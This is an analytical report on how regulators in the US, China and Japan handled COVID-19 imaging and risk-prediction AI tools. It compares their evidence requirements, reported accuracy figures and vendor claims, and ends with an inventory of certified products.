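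The headline credited the FDA with a decision that Aidoc had made. The FDA had published a general policy, and Aidoc had concluded that its product fell under it. That process did not require the FDA to examine the algorithm or judge whether it worked. Aidoc's own account was more accurate than the press's, but it later mentioned the "FDA and CE clearances" of the company's other products. A CE mark is not a clearance, and a hurried reader could easily think the phrase covered the COVID-19 tool.

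Aidoc designed the product to search any CT that included part of the lung, such as an abdominal scan, for ground glass and similar findings. Its announcement cited studies from Brussels, Chicago and Brescia and a report from a New York hospital, in which radiologists had found signs suggestive of COVID-19 in 8–10% of patients scanned for other reasons. Some of these patients were on ordinary wards and nobody suspected they were infected, which is a reason to want such a tool. But the figures don't measure the algorithm's accuracy, and the announcement included no sensitivity or specificity. Where infection is less common than it was in those cities in early 2020, most flags on routine scans could be false.

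CuraCloud made a bigger change to its software. CuraRad-ICH looks for bleeding in the brain on head CT, and the FDA (2020) cleared it as triage software on 13 April 2020, ten days before the imaging policy. CuraCloud then extended it to chest CT to flag signs of pneumonia associated with COVID-19. AuntMinnie's *CuraCloud's AI brain software expands to chest CT* reported that the FDA "is allowing" the new algorithm.

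The clearance is evidence about brain scans only. Blood in the skull and haze in the lungs look different and appear on different scans, and testing a tool on each requires different patients and a different reference standard. CuraCloud may have tested the chest version well, but a hospital can't tell from the clearance whether it did.

RADLogics had a cleared chest product, which made its claim easier to misread. In September 2020 it announced a 510(k) clearance for software that flags a possible pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. *RADLogics Secures FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Chest X-Ray App* (Pennic, 2020) also reported that the company was offering its cleared X-ray and CT products for "patient triage and management" in accordance with the FDA's COVID-19 imaging guidance. That offer was separate from the new clearance, which was for finding air around the lung. The ability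 to find air there is a poor guide to whether software can find ground-glass opacities inside the lung.

A hospital can check such a claim by asking for the clearance number and comparing the indications in the FDA's documents with what the salesperson is offering. The clearance number for CuraRad-ICH, for instance, is K192167. If the vendor is offering the tool for COVID-19 under an enforcement policy, the hospital needs the vendor's test results for the changed version.

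### COViage and the evidence behind an emergency authorisation

The FDA gave COViage a lighter review than clearance requires. The company Dascena designed it to predict which adults hospitalized with confirmed COVID-19 would deteriorate. It uses age, gender, temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and two blood-pressure readings, not scans. It calculates each patient's risk once per stay, when the hospital's records first contain all of these inputs.

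The FDA (2020) authorised COViage on 24 September 2020, concluding from stored patient data that it "may be effective". The agency also waived its quality-system rules for the product. It told clinicians in the accompanying fact sheet that COViage had not undergone the same type of review as a cleared or approved device.

Dascena tested COViage on patients admitted between 1 March and 3 June 2020 to three hospitals that had not supplied training data. It counted patients as having unstable circulation if doctors gave them drugs to support the heart or blood pressure, and as having respiratory failure if doctors put them on an invasive ventilator. FDA's *COViage Instructions for Use* gives the results only as proportions with 95% confidence intervals, ranges that show the uncertainty from a small sample. The following patient counts reproduce all the proportions and intervals.

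| | Unstable circulation | Respiratory failure |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorated | 24 | 25 |
| Flagged among them (sensitivity) | 17 (71%) | 18 (72%) |
| Patients who did not | 141 | 161 |
| Not flagged among them (specificity) | 75 (53%) | 82 (51%) |
| PPV | 17 of 83 = 20% | 18 of 97 = 19% |
| NPV | 75 of 82 = 91% | 82 of 89 = 92% |

COViage flagged about half of all the patients, including seven in ten of those who developed unstable circulation. Flagging half of the patients at random would have caught about half of those cases. Only 24 patients developed unstable circulation, so the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 53% to 89%, and the true advantage over chance could be large or very small. Unstable circulation developed in 15% of all patients, 20% of flagged patients and 9% of unflagged patients. A ward that gave extra monitoring to every flagged patient would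 have watched about five patients for each one who needed it.

Dascena's publicity reported a much more impressive number, an AUC of 0.87, against 0.64 for the Modified Early Warning Score, a common bedside score. Muoio's *CDS algorithm that predicts COVID-19 complications receives Emergency Use Authorization from FDA* printed this alongside the sensitivities of 0.71 and 0.72. But according to HospiMedica's *COVID-19 Machine Learning Algorithm Secures FDA Emergency Use Authorization*, the AUC was for mechanical ventilation assessed 24 hours after the prediction. The FDA's figures cover the whole hospital stay at the threshold built into the product, so they are the ones a hospital should use.

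Part of the FDA's safety reasoning is also questionable. In the fact sheet, it called the risk of missing a deteriorating patient low because COViage "does not deliver negative alerts". Yet the report on the hospital's screen labels unflagged patients "Not High Risk", and in the test seven of the 24 patients whose circulation failed would have carried that label. The FDA did require training for users and warned against relying on the result alone. Its decision was defensible in September 2020, when intensive care units were at risk of filling up, but it isn't evidence that COViage improved care.

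Dascena's authorisation at least put the weak test results where a buyer could read them.

### No emergency authorisation for imaging AI

The FDA's published lists of COVID-19 emergency authorisations contain no AI that reads chest X-rays or CT scans. Most categories cover equipment such as laboratory tests, protective equipment and ventilators. The remaining devices are listed under *Other Medical Device EUAs*, which has eight entries: COViage, another prediction program made by CLEW Medical, a heart-function screening tool, a symptom-screening monitor, a general entry for face masks, and three devices that support the heart or lungs. A vendor who claims an emergency authorisation for COVID-19 imaging AI should have to produce the letter.

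Clearances are harder to check, because the FDA's public list of AI devices gives product names and codes but not the diseases the products cover. It is unclear whether any 510(k) clearance for imaging AI names COVID-19. If a vendor says its clearance does, the indications for use in the FDA's documents will show whether that is true.

### From the pandemic exemptions to the rules of 2026

On 15 January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed permanently exempting whole types of device from 510(k) review. The American College of Radiology (2021) found that these included chest X-ray detection software and radiological triage software. The proposal went much further than the imaging policy, under which a company still needed an existing clearance to modify.

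Radiology societies objected, and the Biden administration withdrew the plan on 16 April 2021. According to AuntMinnie, the department and the FDA found that the plan contained errors and lacked adequate scientific support, and they found no evidence that anyone had consulted the FDA. The plan had also used adverse event reports to judge which devices were safe enough to exempt, although users may under-report such events. A year earlier, the FDA itself had refused to require post-market data for image analysers, partly because there were no adverse event reports.

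The April 2020 policy outlasted the proposal. The FDA's *Transition Plan for Medical Devices That Fall Within Enforcement Policies* (2023) extended it for 180 days after the public health emergency expired on 11 May 2023. On 8 November 2023 the FDA announced that the policy was no longer in effect. Emergency authorisations rest on a separate legal declaration and did not lapse with the policy. A company that wants to sell a COVID-19 function added under the policy now has to get it through ordinary review, so a hospital still using one should ask the vendor whether it passed that review.

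Industry tried again on 22 October 2025, when the consultancy Rubrum Advising petitioned the FDA on behalf of Harrison.ai, a radiology AI company. Rubrum asked the agency to let manufacturers with an existing clearance release new detection, diagnosis and triage software without another 510(k), provided they monitored it after sale and met conditions on transparency and training. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai argued that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States because of regulation, not technology. It also pointed to a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033.

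Most of the more than 45 comments opposed the petition. The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations, wrote that the current system "successfully filters out under-performing algorithms" (Radiology Business, *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*). The FDA rejected the petition on 1 April 2026.

The FDA disputed the petitioners' argument that radiologists would readily notice if the software got worse, because the true diagnosis is often unavailable until after an error has done harm. A radiologist looking at a suspicious mammogram, for example, may need a biopsy to find out whether the software was right. With COVID-19, a PCR result often arrives within days, so a hospital could catch errors more easily, but only if someone compares the result with the software's output. The FDA also objected that, under the petition, manufacturers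 would in effect have decided how much monitoring a device needed, and the agency would have had no way to evaluate their plans.

The FDA suggested that manufacturers use predetermined change control plans instead. In such a plan, which is part of the original submission, a company describes future changes to its software and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), lawyers who summarised the final guidance of August 2025, stress that the company must make the changes exactly as the plan specifies. For example, a company could plan to retrain a pneumonia detector on scans from new machines and set a minimum sensitivity for each version. Turning a brain-haemorrhage program into a lung program would change what the device is for, and would normally need its own submission.

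Under a change control plan, the FDA reviews planned changes before they are made, whereas the 2020 policy had no review. These plans also allow software to change after a hospital has tested it. According to King & Spalding, an earlier version of the guidance, from December 2024, recommended that labelling mention a device's plan and describe each change made under it. Buyers should check that the version they will receive is the one tested in the study the brochure cites.

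Ordinary clearance remains the main route, and the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through it in 2025. In September 2026 it cleared a DeepHealth program that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). The FDA has been slower to measure how these products perform once hospitals use them. In September 2025 it asked the public how to do this, but the triage rule still does not routinely require collecting such data.

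## Reading the Chinese and Japanese approvals

Under the FDA's enforcement policy, companies could sell COVID-19 imaging software in the United States without publishing any test results. China and Japan reviewed this software before sale. China's regulator published what evidence it wanted from manufacturers, and Japan's health ministry published the results it accepted, including the number of false alarms. A buyer can therefore see how far a company's claim goes beyond its tests. The products all read CT scans, not X-rays.

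### What the Chinese criteria required

China sorts medical devices into classes I to III, with class III the riskiest. The National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) itself decides whether domestic class III devices can be sold, and its permission is called registration. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR)'s 2021 registration rules, *医疗器械注册与备案管理办法*, registration follows a review of the device's safety, effectiveness and quality.

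In 2020 China issued provisional criteria, *肺炎CT影像辅助分诊与评估软件审评要点（试行）* ("Review criteria for software assisting the triage and assessment of pneumonia on CT"), for software that flags suspected COVID-19 patients and measures how much of the lung is affected in confirmed patients. China put this software in class III, whereas icometrix's measuring software was in class I in Europe.

To develop the software, a manufacturer needed in principle at least 2,000 CT scans of confirmed COVID-19 patients. The scans had to come from at least three hospitals, including one in a badly affected area, and cover both early and progressing disease. The manufacturer also had to report how many of its scans showed other pneumonias, and analyse how accuracy varied with the scanner, the stage of illness and the presence of similar diseases.

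The triage function then needed a clinical trial, which could use stored scans. The measuring function did not need one, because measurement does not count as decision support under the criteria. Trial scans had to be separate from the development scans and come from hospitals in different regions. The regulator advised enrolling consecutive patients, which makes it harder for a company to select easy cases.

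The trial needs only one group of patients, with no comparison group of radiologists working without the software. The company sets a target for sensitivity and another for specificity, and must show that the software beats both. It can take the targets from a recognised medical or standards body or from pooled studies of radiologists' accuracy. The criteria include a worked example:

| | Target | Expected result | Scans needed |
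|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 95% | 231 positive |
| Specificity | 80% | 85% | 466 negative |

The example uses a two-sided significance level of 5% and a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance that the trial succeeds if the software is as good as expected. An exact binomial test reproduces both sample sizes and gives the pass marks they imply. If the true sensitivity were only 90%, the software would miss about 23 of 231 positive scans on average, and the chance of missing 14 or fewer would be just under 2.5%. The software therefore passes if it misses at most 14, a measured sensitivity of at least 93.9%. For specificity, it can raise at most 76 false alarms among 466 negative scans, a measured specificity of at least 83.7%. The company adds 5–10% more patients to allow for dropouts.

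The 90% and 80% figures are examples, and each company had to justify its own targets. A trial can succeed by meeting a low target, so buyers should ask for the targets along with the results.

### The patients missing from the Chinese trial

The criteria define a positive case as a suspected COVID-19 patient whose scan shows signs of pneumonia, and a negative case as one whose scan shows none. A patient with influenza or bacterial pneumonia who is not suspected of having COVID-19 fits neither definition. Software that flags every pneumonia, whatever the cause, could easily pass this trial.

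Suppose a program reaches 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity in such a trial but can't tell one pneumonia from another. A hospital uses it on 1,000 patients with fever, of whom 100 have COVID-19 pneumonia, 300 have another pneumonia and 600 have neither the virus nor pneumonia. The program flags 95 of the 100, 285 of the 300 and 90 of the 600, so only about one flag in five is correct. A buyer who applied the trial's 85% specificity to all 900 uninfected patients would have expected about two in five.

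The definition of a negative case also hides missed infections. An infected patient with clear lungs has no signs of pneumonia, so the trial can count that patient as negative and the software as correct when it flags nothing. The trial need not use PCR at all, since a company could use a clinical diagnosis that took the scan into account, or a panel of expert readers, as the reference standard.

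These choices made some sense in early 2020. In a fever clinic in a badly hit city, much of the pneumonia was COVID-19, and isolating everyone with pneumonia until a laboratory result arrived was a cautious policy. The regulator told companies to pay particular attention to missed cases. It also considered detection and diagnosis software riskier than triage software and in principle required separate registrations for them, so the certificate did not cover telling COVID-19 from influenza. The case for these choices weakens once other pneumonias outnumber COVID-19.

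Evidence on other pneumonias may still exist, because the company had to analyse how they affected accuracy during development. The instructions for use must summarise the training, performance tests and clinical evaluation, so a hospital can check them for a specificity calculated among patients with other pneumonias.

### Updates, and the registration of InferRead CT Pneumonia

Companies could retrain this software during the epidemic without first applying to the NMPA. Under the criteria, this was a data-driven update, in which new scans change the program's settings but not its algorithm. Companies had to control these updates through their own quality systems and be able to restore the approved version. Within a month of the epidemic's end, they had to apply for approval of all such updates together. They had to apply promptly for approval of a change to the algorithm or any other major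 update.

The FDA reviews planned changes in advance through change control plans, but China let companies retrain their software and submit an application explaining the changes after the epidemic. The criteria give no date or test for the end of the epidemic, so a Chinese hospital could have used an unreviewed version for years. Hospitals should ask which version the trial tested, which version they have, and whether the company submitted the later application.

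The NMPA registered release version 1 of InferRead CT Pneumonia, by the Beijing company Infervision, as a class III device on 26 March 2021, according to Beijing Municipal Government's table of approved products (*获批产品信息表*). The software displays and measures lung CT scans and recognises pneumonia. It may help with triage prompts for adults with suspected COVID-19 and with assessing confirmed patients. Only trained doctors may use it, and they may not base a clinical decision on it alone.

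The NMPA also recommended that Infervision keep studying how well the algorithm generalises to data unlike its training data, and analyse the product's use every year. Generalisation was already among the main concerns of *深度学习辅助决策医疗器械软件审评要点*, China's general criteria for deep-learning software that supports decisions. The recommendations look like standard wording, because the same table has nearly identical ones for a program that finds fractures and another that flags narrowed coronary arteries. The NMPA was much more specific about a program that calculates blood flow in the heart's arteries, recommending further clinical research on results between 0.75 and 0.85. It could likewise have recommended that Infervision study patients with influenza.

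The registration ran until 25 March 2026, and it is unclear whether Infervision renewed it. The Beijing Municipal Medical Products Administration lists the program among the city's registered AI devices, but that list predates the expiry. A hospital can find out by asking Infervision for a current certificate under registration number 20213210210.

InferRead was not the only product of its kind approved in China. Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Approval of AI-Based Medical Devices in China From 2020 to 2025*, counted six approvals of pneumonia CT triage and assessment software by June 2025. Of the 123 class III AI devices they found, 116 had clinical trials as their main evidence. This is stricter than the usual practice in Europe or America for this kind of software, though the trials of the pneumonia products may have left out the hardest patients.

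### InferRead's two tests in Japan

Japan approved InferRead more than nine months before China did. CES Descartes applied on 12 May 2020, and the health ministry (MHLW) dated its review 3 June. The ministry published the review as *COVID-19 肺炎の画像診断支援プログラムの承認について* (2020) ("On the approval of a diagnostic imaging support program for COVID-19 pneumonia"), a title it reused for later products.

Infervision trained the program on confirmed and suspected cases from China in January and February 2020. The program rates the likelihood that a scan contains findings typical of COVID-19 pneumonia as high, medium, low or 0%. The approval covers only this use. The program does not determine whether a patient is infected, or even whether the patient has pneumonia, and doctors may not use it alone for screening or a definite diagnosis.

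For the first approval, radiologists sorted Japanese CT scans into three groups: normal lungs, pneumonia with findings typical of COVID-19, and other pneumonia. The ministry compared their answers with the program's, counting the program's medium and high results as positive. Later, a new test compared the program with PCR or antigen results, and CES Descartes applied on 20 July to add that test to the approval.

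| What counted as positive | Positive scans flagged | Negative scans left unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists saw findings typical of COVID-19 | 28 of 33 (84.8%) | 81 of 141 (57.4%) |
| PCR or antigen test positive | 64 of 83 (77.1%) | 97 of 107 (90.7%) |
| Test positive and pneumonia visible | 63 of 72 (87.5%) | 107 of 118 (90.7%) |

In the first test, the program raised 60 false alarms among 141 scans, so most of its 88 flags were wrong. The review reports sensitivity as a percentage but gives only the counts needed to calculate specificity. The test could not show whether InferRead detects infection, because the reference standard was another reading of the same image. It did include other pneumonias, which the Chinese trial design excluded.

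Specificity rose from 57% to 91% between the two applications, but the ministry recorded no change to the product's specification. The reference standard and the patients had changed. The ministry noted that the hospitals in the new test differed in their patients, severity of illness, scanners and slice thickness, and that these differences may have influenced the result. A buyer who sees only "specificity 90.7%" in a brochure would not know that the same program had done far worse a few weeks earlier.

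The new test also gave a figure for infected patients with clear lungs: InferRead flagged one of 11.

### Ali-M3 and its developer's figures

Alibaba's research arm, DAMO Academy, developed Ali-M3, and the Japanese medical company M3 brought it to market through its subsidiary MIC Medical. The program marks suspicious areas on a CT scan and gives a confidence score from 0 to 1. Its developer reported 98.5% sensitivity and 99.2% specificity.

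MHLW (2020) approved Ali-M3 in late June after a test with much weaker results. The AUC was 0.780 in 704 patients with known PCR results.

| Ali-M3's result | PCR positive | PCR negative | Share infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (above 0.751) | 204 | 75 | 73% |
| Medium (0.1 to 0.751) | 89 | 162 | 35% |
| Low (below 0.1) | 34 | 140 | 20% |

The ministry counted both high and medium results as positive, which gives 89.6% sensitivity and 37.1% specificity. Ali-M3 flagged three-quarters of the patients, but only 55% of those it flagged were infected, compared with 46% of the whole group. The separate levels are more useful, since 73% of patients with a high result were infected. Even so, one in five patients with a low result was infected.

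Ikenoue, Kataoka and colleagues published a fuller account of the Japanese data in November 2021, *Accuracy of deep learning-based computed tomography diagnostic system for COVID-19*. They studied consecutive patients from 11 large hospitals who had both a CT and a PCR test between January and April 2020. Their main analysis covers 617 patients with symptoms, of whom 289 were PCR positive. The AUC was 0.797, and the results at each threshold were as follows.

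| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80.6% | 68.3% |
| 0.4 | 83.7% | 61.2% |
| 0.3 | 85.4% | 54.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.2% | 43.2% |
| 0.1 | 91.0% | 37.5% |

Alibaba had used a threshold of 0.5 during development, so the top row is the fairest comparison with its own figures. Those figures imply that Ali-M3 would miss 15 of every 1,000 infected patients and falsely flag 8 of every 1,000 uninfected ones. In the Japanese hospitals, it missed 194 per 1,000 infected patients and falsely flagged 317 per 1,000 uninfected ones. No threshold in the table produced results close to Alibaba's.

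The gap has several causes. Alibaba had assembled its COVID-19 cases and comparison cases separately, which tends to inflate accuracy. It had also counted some PCR-negative patients as infected because of their CT findings, so its reference standard depended partly on how the scans looked. Ikenoue and colleagues used PCR alone. They also simulated a correction for the infections that PCR misses, which raised specificity at 0.5 to 81.3%. That still leaves 187 false positives per 1,000 uninfected patients, so missed infections explain only part of the gap.

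Accuracy also depended heavily on who was in the scanner.

| Patients | Number | AUC | Sensitivity / specificity at 0.5 | Sensitivity / specificity at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With symptoms | 617 | 0.80 | 80.6% / 68.3% | 89.2% / 43.2% |
| Of these, needing oxygen | 223 | 0.83 | 88.7% / 57.9% | 97.9% / 34.9% |
| Of these, CT slices under 3 mm | 320 | 0.83 | 82.6% / 69.7% | 94.2% / 51.5% |
| Without symptoms | 86 | 0.62 | 51.4% / 59.2% | 73.0% / 44.9% |

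(The article prints the final pair in the opposite order, but lowering a threshold cannot lower sensitivity.) Sensitivity was about 70% in the first days of symptoms and reached 100% by days 10 to 11. In people without symptoms, the program did little better than guessing at 0.5, and Ikenoue and colleagues advise against using it to screen them.

They do recommend it for excluding COVID-19 in patients with symptoms, at the lower threshold of 0.2. Their results make this hard to accept as a general rule. About 173 patients scored below 0.2, and 31 of them (18%) were infected. Sending those patients to an ordinary ward would have put others at risk. The case is better for patients who needed oxygen, because two of the 46 unflagged patients were infected, but 46 is a small number to base a ward policy on.

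The Japanese patients were also an easier test than they might have been, because Japan had very little influenza that season and few patients in the study had another viral pneumonia. Most of the many false alarms came from other conditions. *COVID-19肺炎画像解析プログラム Ali-M3* (2020), the Ali-M3 label published by the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), tells users to expect medium or high scores from other viral pneumonias and from organising pneumonia, a patchy inflammation of the lung with many possible causes.

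M3 (2020) announced software that "specifies a confidence level of infection", but under the approval the score expresses only how likely the scan is to contain findings typical of COVID-19 pneumonia. The ministry also had not evaluated whether Ali-M3 marks the right areas of the image. It accepted the marks as a reference for the doctor.

### A model sponsored by Fujifilm, tested on the same hospitals' patients

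Researchers also tested a second program on data from the same hospitals. Kataoka, Baba and colleagues (2022), in *Development and external validation of a deep learning-based computed tomography classification system*, trained a network on scans from Japanese hospitals and public collections abroad. Its AUC was 0.978 on scans held out from those sources, but 0.76 on 720 consecutive patients from the 11 hospitals. At the lower of its two thresholds, the network had 86.9% sensitivity and 43.2% specificity, and at the higher one both were about 72%. It gave no result for another 20 patients, mostly because their files were missing slices or technical data.

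Kataoka and colleagues also ran the network on 150 scans of interstitial lung disease, a group of inflammatory and scarring conditions. One hospital had taken all the scans before the pandemic, so any that the network flagged as COVID-19 were false positives.

| Type of disease | Scans | Wrongly flagged as COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual interstitial pneumonia | 70 | 1 |
| Nonspecific interstitial pneumonia | 50 | 9 |
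| Organising pneumonia | 30 | 18 |

The errors on organising pneumonia are understandable, since COVID-19 can produce the same pattern late in the illness and radiologists struggle with it too. A single specificity figure for all other lung disease would have hidden these errors.

Fujifilm sponsored the work, and its employees helped design the study and prepare the article. An independent contractor checked the data against hospital records at three of the sites. The sponsorship is a reason for caution about favourable results, but it is unlikely to explain the fall from 0.978 to 0.76, which is unfavourable to the company. The article does not name a product, so the network may not be identical to the one Fujifilm sells.

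Ali-M3 and the Fujifilm-sponsored network came from different companies and were trained on different scans, yet their AUCs on largely the same patients were 0.78 and 0.76. This suggests that much of the limit on accuracy comes from the scan itself. A follow-up by several of the same researchers, *Integrated model for COVID-19 diagnosis based on computed tomography artificial intelligence* (Kataoka, Kimura and colleagues, 2022), supports this. It combined Ali-M3's score with seven routine blood results, which raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.90 in 213 patients from these hospitals who had been held out of training. Part of that gain may come from white blood cell counts, which were more than twice as high in the typical uninfected patient as in the typical infected one. In a winter with a lot of influenza, which often leaves the count low, the blood results might help less.

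### Why the ministry accepted so many false alarms

In its reviews of InferRead, Ali-M3 and a later program from Fujitsu, the ministry raised the likely number of false positives as a concern, then gave much the same reasons for approving each program.

Japan's health ministry argued that the programs responded to COVID-19 findings as designed and detected a fairly high share of them. It reasoned that doctors would weigh each flag alongside symptoms and other tests, so fewer false alarms would lead to a wrong diagnosis. The programs might also keep doctors from overlooking suspicious scans. In June 2020, Japan had just lifted its state of emergency, and the ministry wanted tools in place before a second and third wave. It judged the programs acceptable as an aid to reading scans, provided that users knew the programs' limits.

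The argument about missed scans is reasonable for a tool that a doctor consults after forming an opinion, which is the use Fujifilm's label specifies. The argument that doctors will filter out false alarms is a prediction about behaviour, and the ministry cited no test of it. A doctor can dismiss a flag on a patient with obvious heart failure, but a flag is hard to dismiss on a feverish patient with patchy lungs and no PCR result, the kind of patient the hospital bought the software for.

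Once the first products were on the market, their weak specificity became the standard for the next ones.

| Product | Approval | Infected / uninfected patients tested | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali-M3 | June 2020 | 327 / 377 | 89.6% | 37.1% |
| Fujifilm FS-AI693 | 2021 | 112 / 105 | 87.5% | 37.1% |
| Fujitsu HOPE LifeMark-CAD | December 2021 | 120 / 81 | 85.0% | 45.7% |
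| Canon SCO-PA01 | June 2022 | 87 / 87 | 88.5% | 47.1% |

In its review of the Canon program, MHLW (2022) acknowledged the high number of false positives but accepted the product because it could expect accuracy similar to that of products already approved. This resembles the American comparison with a predicate device. The ministry also skipped consulting outside experts on Ali-M3, Fujitsu's program and Canon's because it judged that they raised no issues beyond those the experts had considered for an earlier product. In June 2022 the ministry was still approving new products on the emergency reasoning of two years earlier.

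The Fujifilm test was harder than its accuracy figures show. According to PMDA's *COVID-19 肺炎画像解析プログラム FS-AI693 型* (2025), the product's label, 73 of the 105 uninfected patients had visible pneumonia. When only the program's "high" result counted as positive, sensitivity was 73.2% and specificity was 70.5%. The program flagged two of the ten infected patients who had no visible pneumonia.

Fujitsu's program gave odd results on the same kind of patient. Fujitsu had trained it on 368 scans from a single hospital, 188 with COVID-19 pneumonia and 180 without pneumonia (MHLW, 2021), so it had no scans of other pneumonias to learn from. In the label, PMDA's *HOPE LifeMark-CAD 肺炎画像解析支援プログラム for COVID-19* (2024), Fujitsu reports that the program flagged 85% of infected patients whether or not a doctor could see pneumonia on the scan. It also flagged 17 of the 32 uninfected patients with clear lungs,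 which makes the 85% less impressive. Fujitsu suggests that the program may be picking up faint features and warns that its accuracy on scans without visible pneumonia may not hold for all such images. A hospital considering the program would want to see the result repeated elsewhere.

### The conditions, and what became of them

The ministry attached a condition to each first approval. Because the data were limited, the company had to study the product's performance and usefulness after launch and give users up-to-date information as necessary. The ministry also wanted the thresholds for Ali-M3 and Fujitsu's program checked on difficult images, because the approval tests had included too few of them. A buyer of a conditionally approved product can therefore ask for the study, when it was done and which patients it included.

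InferRead had its new test within weeks. The test measured accuracy against PCR and antigen results but not usefulness, which the original condition had also covered. The ministry then replaced that condition with a looser one that required the company to keep the product's performance in mind and pass on necessary information to users, since knowledge of the disease was still limited.

The article by Ikenoue and colleagues on Ali-M3 appeared 16 months after the approval, but it is not the promised study, because its hospital data date from before the approval and PMDA checked them during its review. The label describes 749 patients, of whom 704 were analysable. The article also starts from 749, and its patients with and without symptoms add up to 703, so these are almost certainly the same people. The later work with blood tests used them again, so three sets of published results for Ali-M3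 come from one group of first-wave patients. M3 had offered the program free to 100 medical sites for four months, which would have been a good opportunity to collect new cases.

Fujitsu's May 2024 label and Fujifilm's October 2025 label still carry the condition, and the only clinical results in them come from small tests of 201 and 217 patients. Either company may have sent further results to the regulator without publishing them. A hospital can ask for these results, and getting no answer would suggest that the approval test is still the only evidence.

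Fujifilm's program remains in the company's range. *セキュリティ関連情報* (2026), a support notice from April, lists it among the components of the SYNAPSE VINCENT imaging system. The label warns users that the program was trained on images collected before July 2020, when no patient had been vaccinated and the later variants had not appeared.

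## Listing the certified tools and where hospitals used them

Fujifilm's public label lists the program's purpose, approval number and test results, so a hospital can check a salesperson's claims against it. Few European products have such a public document. For many COVID-19 tools, the easiest information to find about their legal status is in a press release or a catalogue entry that the manufacturer supplied.

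An inventory made from such claims should keep three groups apart:

- products with a certificate and a COVID-19 claim;
- products with a certificate for another purpose, which companies promoted for COVID-19;
- products that hospitals used with no certificate.

A product can change groups. Doctors in Wuhan used InferRead CT Pneumonia months before Japan approved it and more than a year before China registered it. Each entry therefore needs a country and a date, as well as a version number because companies update software.

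### Checking a vendor's claim

The strongest evidence that a tool was certified is a document from whoever granted the permission. For Japan, a regulator's presentation, Mikami's *PMDA’s activity against COVID-19*, gives the approval dates of InferRead and Ali-M3, and the ministry's reviews and the product labels state their purposes. The equivalent document in the United States is the FDA's letter, and in Europe it is the notified body's certificate or, for class I devices, the company's own declaration. Secondary pages can disagree about dates. The Belgian research institute imec, which helped develop icolung, announced the tool's CE mark on 23 April 2020 in *icolung for chest CT in COVID-19 receives CE marking*, while NICE gives May, and the date on the declaration would show which is right.

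*Current and emerging artificial intelligence applications in chest imaging* (Schalekamp, Klein and van Leeuwen, 2021) lists the CE-marked AI products for chest X-ray and CT, more than 40 in all. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Software with CE Mark for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Fanni, Marcucci and colleagues, 2023) lists 26 products for X-rays alone, and only two of them, CAD4COVID-XRay and qXR, include COVID-19 among their target diseases. The Royal College of Radiologists keeps a register of AI in British hospitals, with each product's class and some deployment dates.

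However, a catalogue may only repeat the vendor's claims. The entry *SenseCare-Lung Pro* on Grand Challenge, a medical-imaging website, lists the vendor as its information source and leaves the field for intended use under the CE mark blank. Schalekamp and colleagues work at Radboud university medical center, which helped develop CAD4COVID-CT, according to AuntMinnie's *Thirona unveils AI software for COVID-19 analysis*. Their list is probably right about that product, but it is not independent confirmation.

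In the table below, "by September 2021" means that Schalekamp and colleagues listed a CE mark by then. The company may have obtained the mark much earlier.

| Group | Product (maker) | Image | Stated purpose | Certificate | Date | Best record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claim | icolung (icometrix) | CT | Measuring lung involvement in COVID-19 | EU: CE mark, class I | April or May 2020 | NICE |
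| COVID-19 claim | InferRead CT Pneumonia (Infervision) | CT | Rating the likelihood of findings typical of COVID-19 pneumonia | Japan: approval | 3 June 2020 | MHLW |
| COVID-19 claim | InferRead CT Pneumonia (Infervision) | CT | Triage prompts for suspected patients, assessment of confirmed ones | China: class III registration | 26 March 2021 | Beijing government table |
| COVID-19 claim | Ali-M3 (Alibaba, MIC Medical) | CT | As InferRead in Japan | Japan: approval | 29 June 2020 | MHLW |
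| COVID-19 claim | SenseCare-Lung Pro (SenseTime) | CT | Finding nodules and pneumonia, including COVID-19 | EU: CE mark, class IIb | Announced 4 November 2020 | Grand Challenge, from the vendor |
| COVID-19 claim | FS-AI693 (Fujifilm) | CT | As InferRead in Japan | Japan: approval | 2021 | PMDA |
| COVID-19 claim | HOPE LifeMark-CAD (Fujitsu) | CT | As InferRead in Japan | Japan: approval | December 2021 | MHLW |
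| COVID-19 claim | SCO-PA01 (Canon) | CT | As InferRead in Japan | Japan: approval | June 2022 | MHLW |
| COVID-19 claim | CAD4COVID-CT and CAD4COVID-XRay (Thirona) | CT, X-ray | Triage of suspected COVID-19 | EU: CE mark | By September 2021 | Schalekamp and colleagues |
| Other purpose | red dot (behold.ai) | X-ray | Identifying normal X-rays | EU: CE mark, class IIa | April 2020 | Imaging Technology News, from the company |
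| Other purpose | qXR (Qure.ai) | X-ray | Detecting suspected abnormalities in the chest | EU: CE mark, later class IIb under the MDR | By September 2021; MDR, February 2023 | Royal College of Radiologists |
| Other purpose | INSIGHT CXR (Lunit) | X-ray | Detecting 11 kinds of finding | EU: CE mark | By September 2021 | Schalekamp and colleagues |
| Other purpose | AI-Rad Companion CT (Siemens Healthineers) | CT | Detecting more than one kind of chest disease | EU: CE mark | By September 2021 | Schalekamp and colleagues |
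| Other purpose | DoctorNet JLK-CRP (JLK) | X-ray | Rating the likelihood of findings typical of infectious pneumonia | Japan: approval | December 2021 | MHLW |
| No certificate when used | InferRead CT Pneumonia (Infervision) | CT | Screening suspected patients | China: application not yet made | February 2020 | MHLW, for the application date |
| No certificate when used | Alibaba's CT system | CT | Assessing suspected and confirmed patients | None | Early 2020 | Ikenoue and colleagues |

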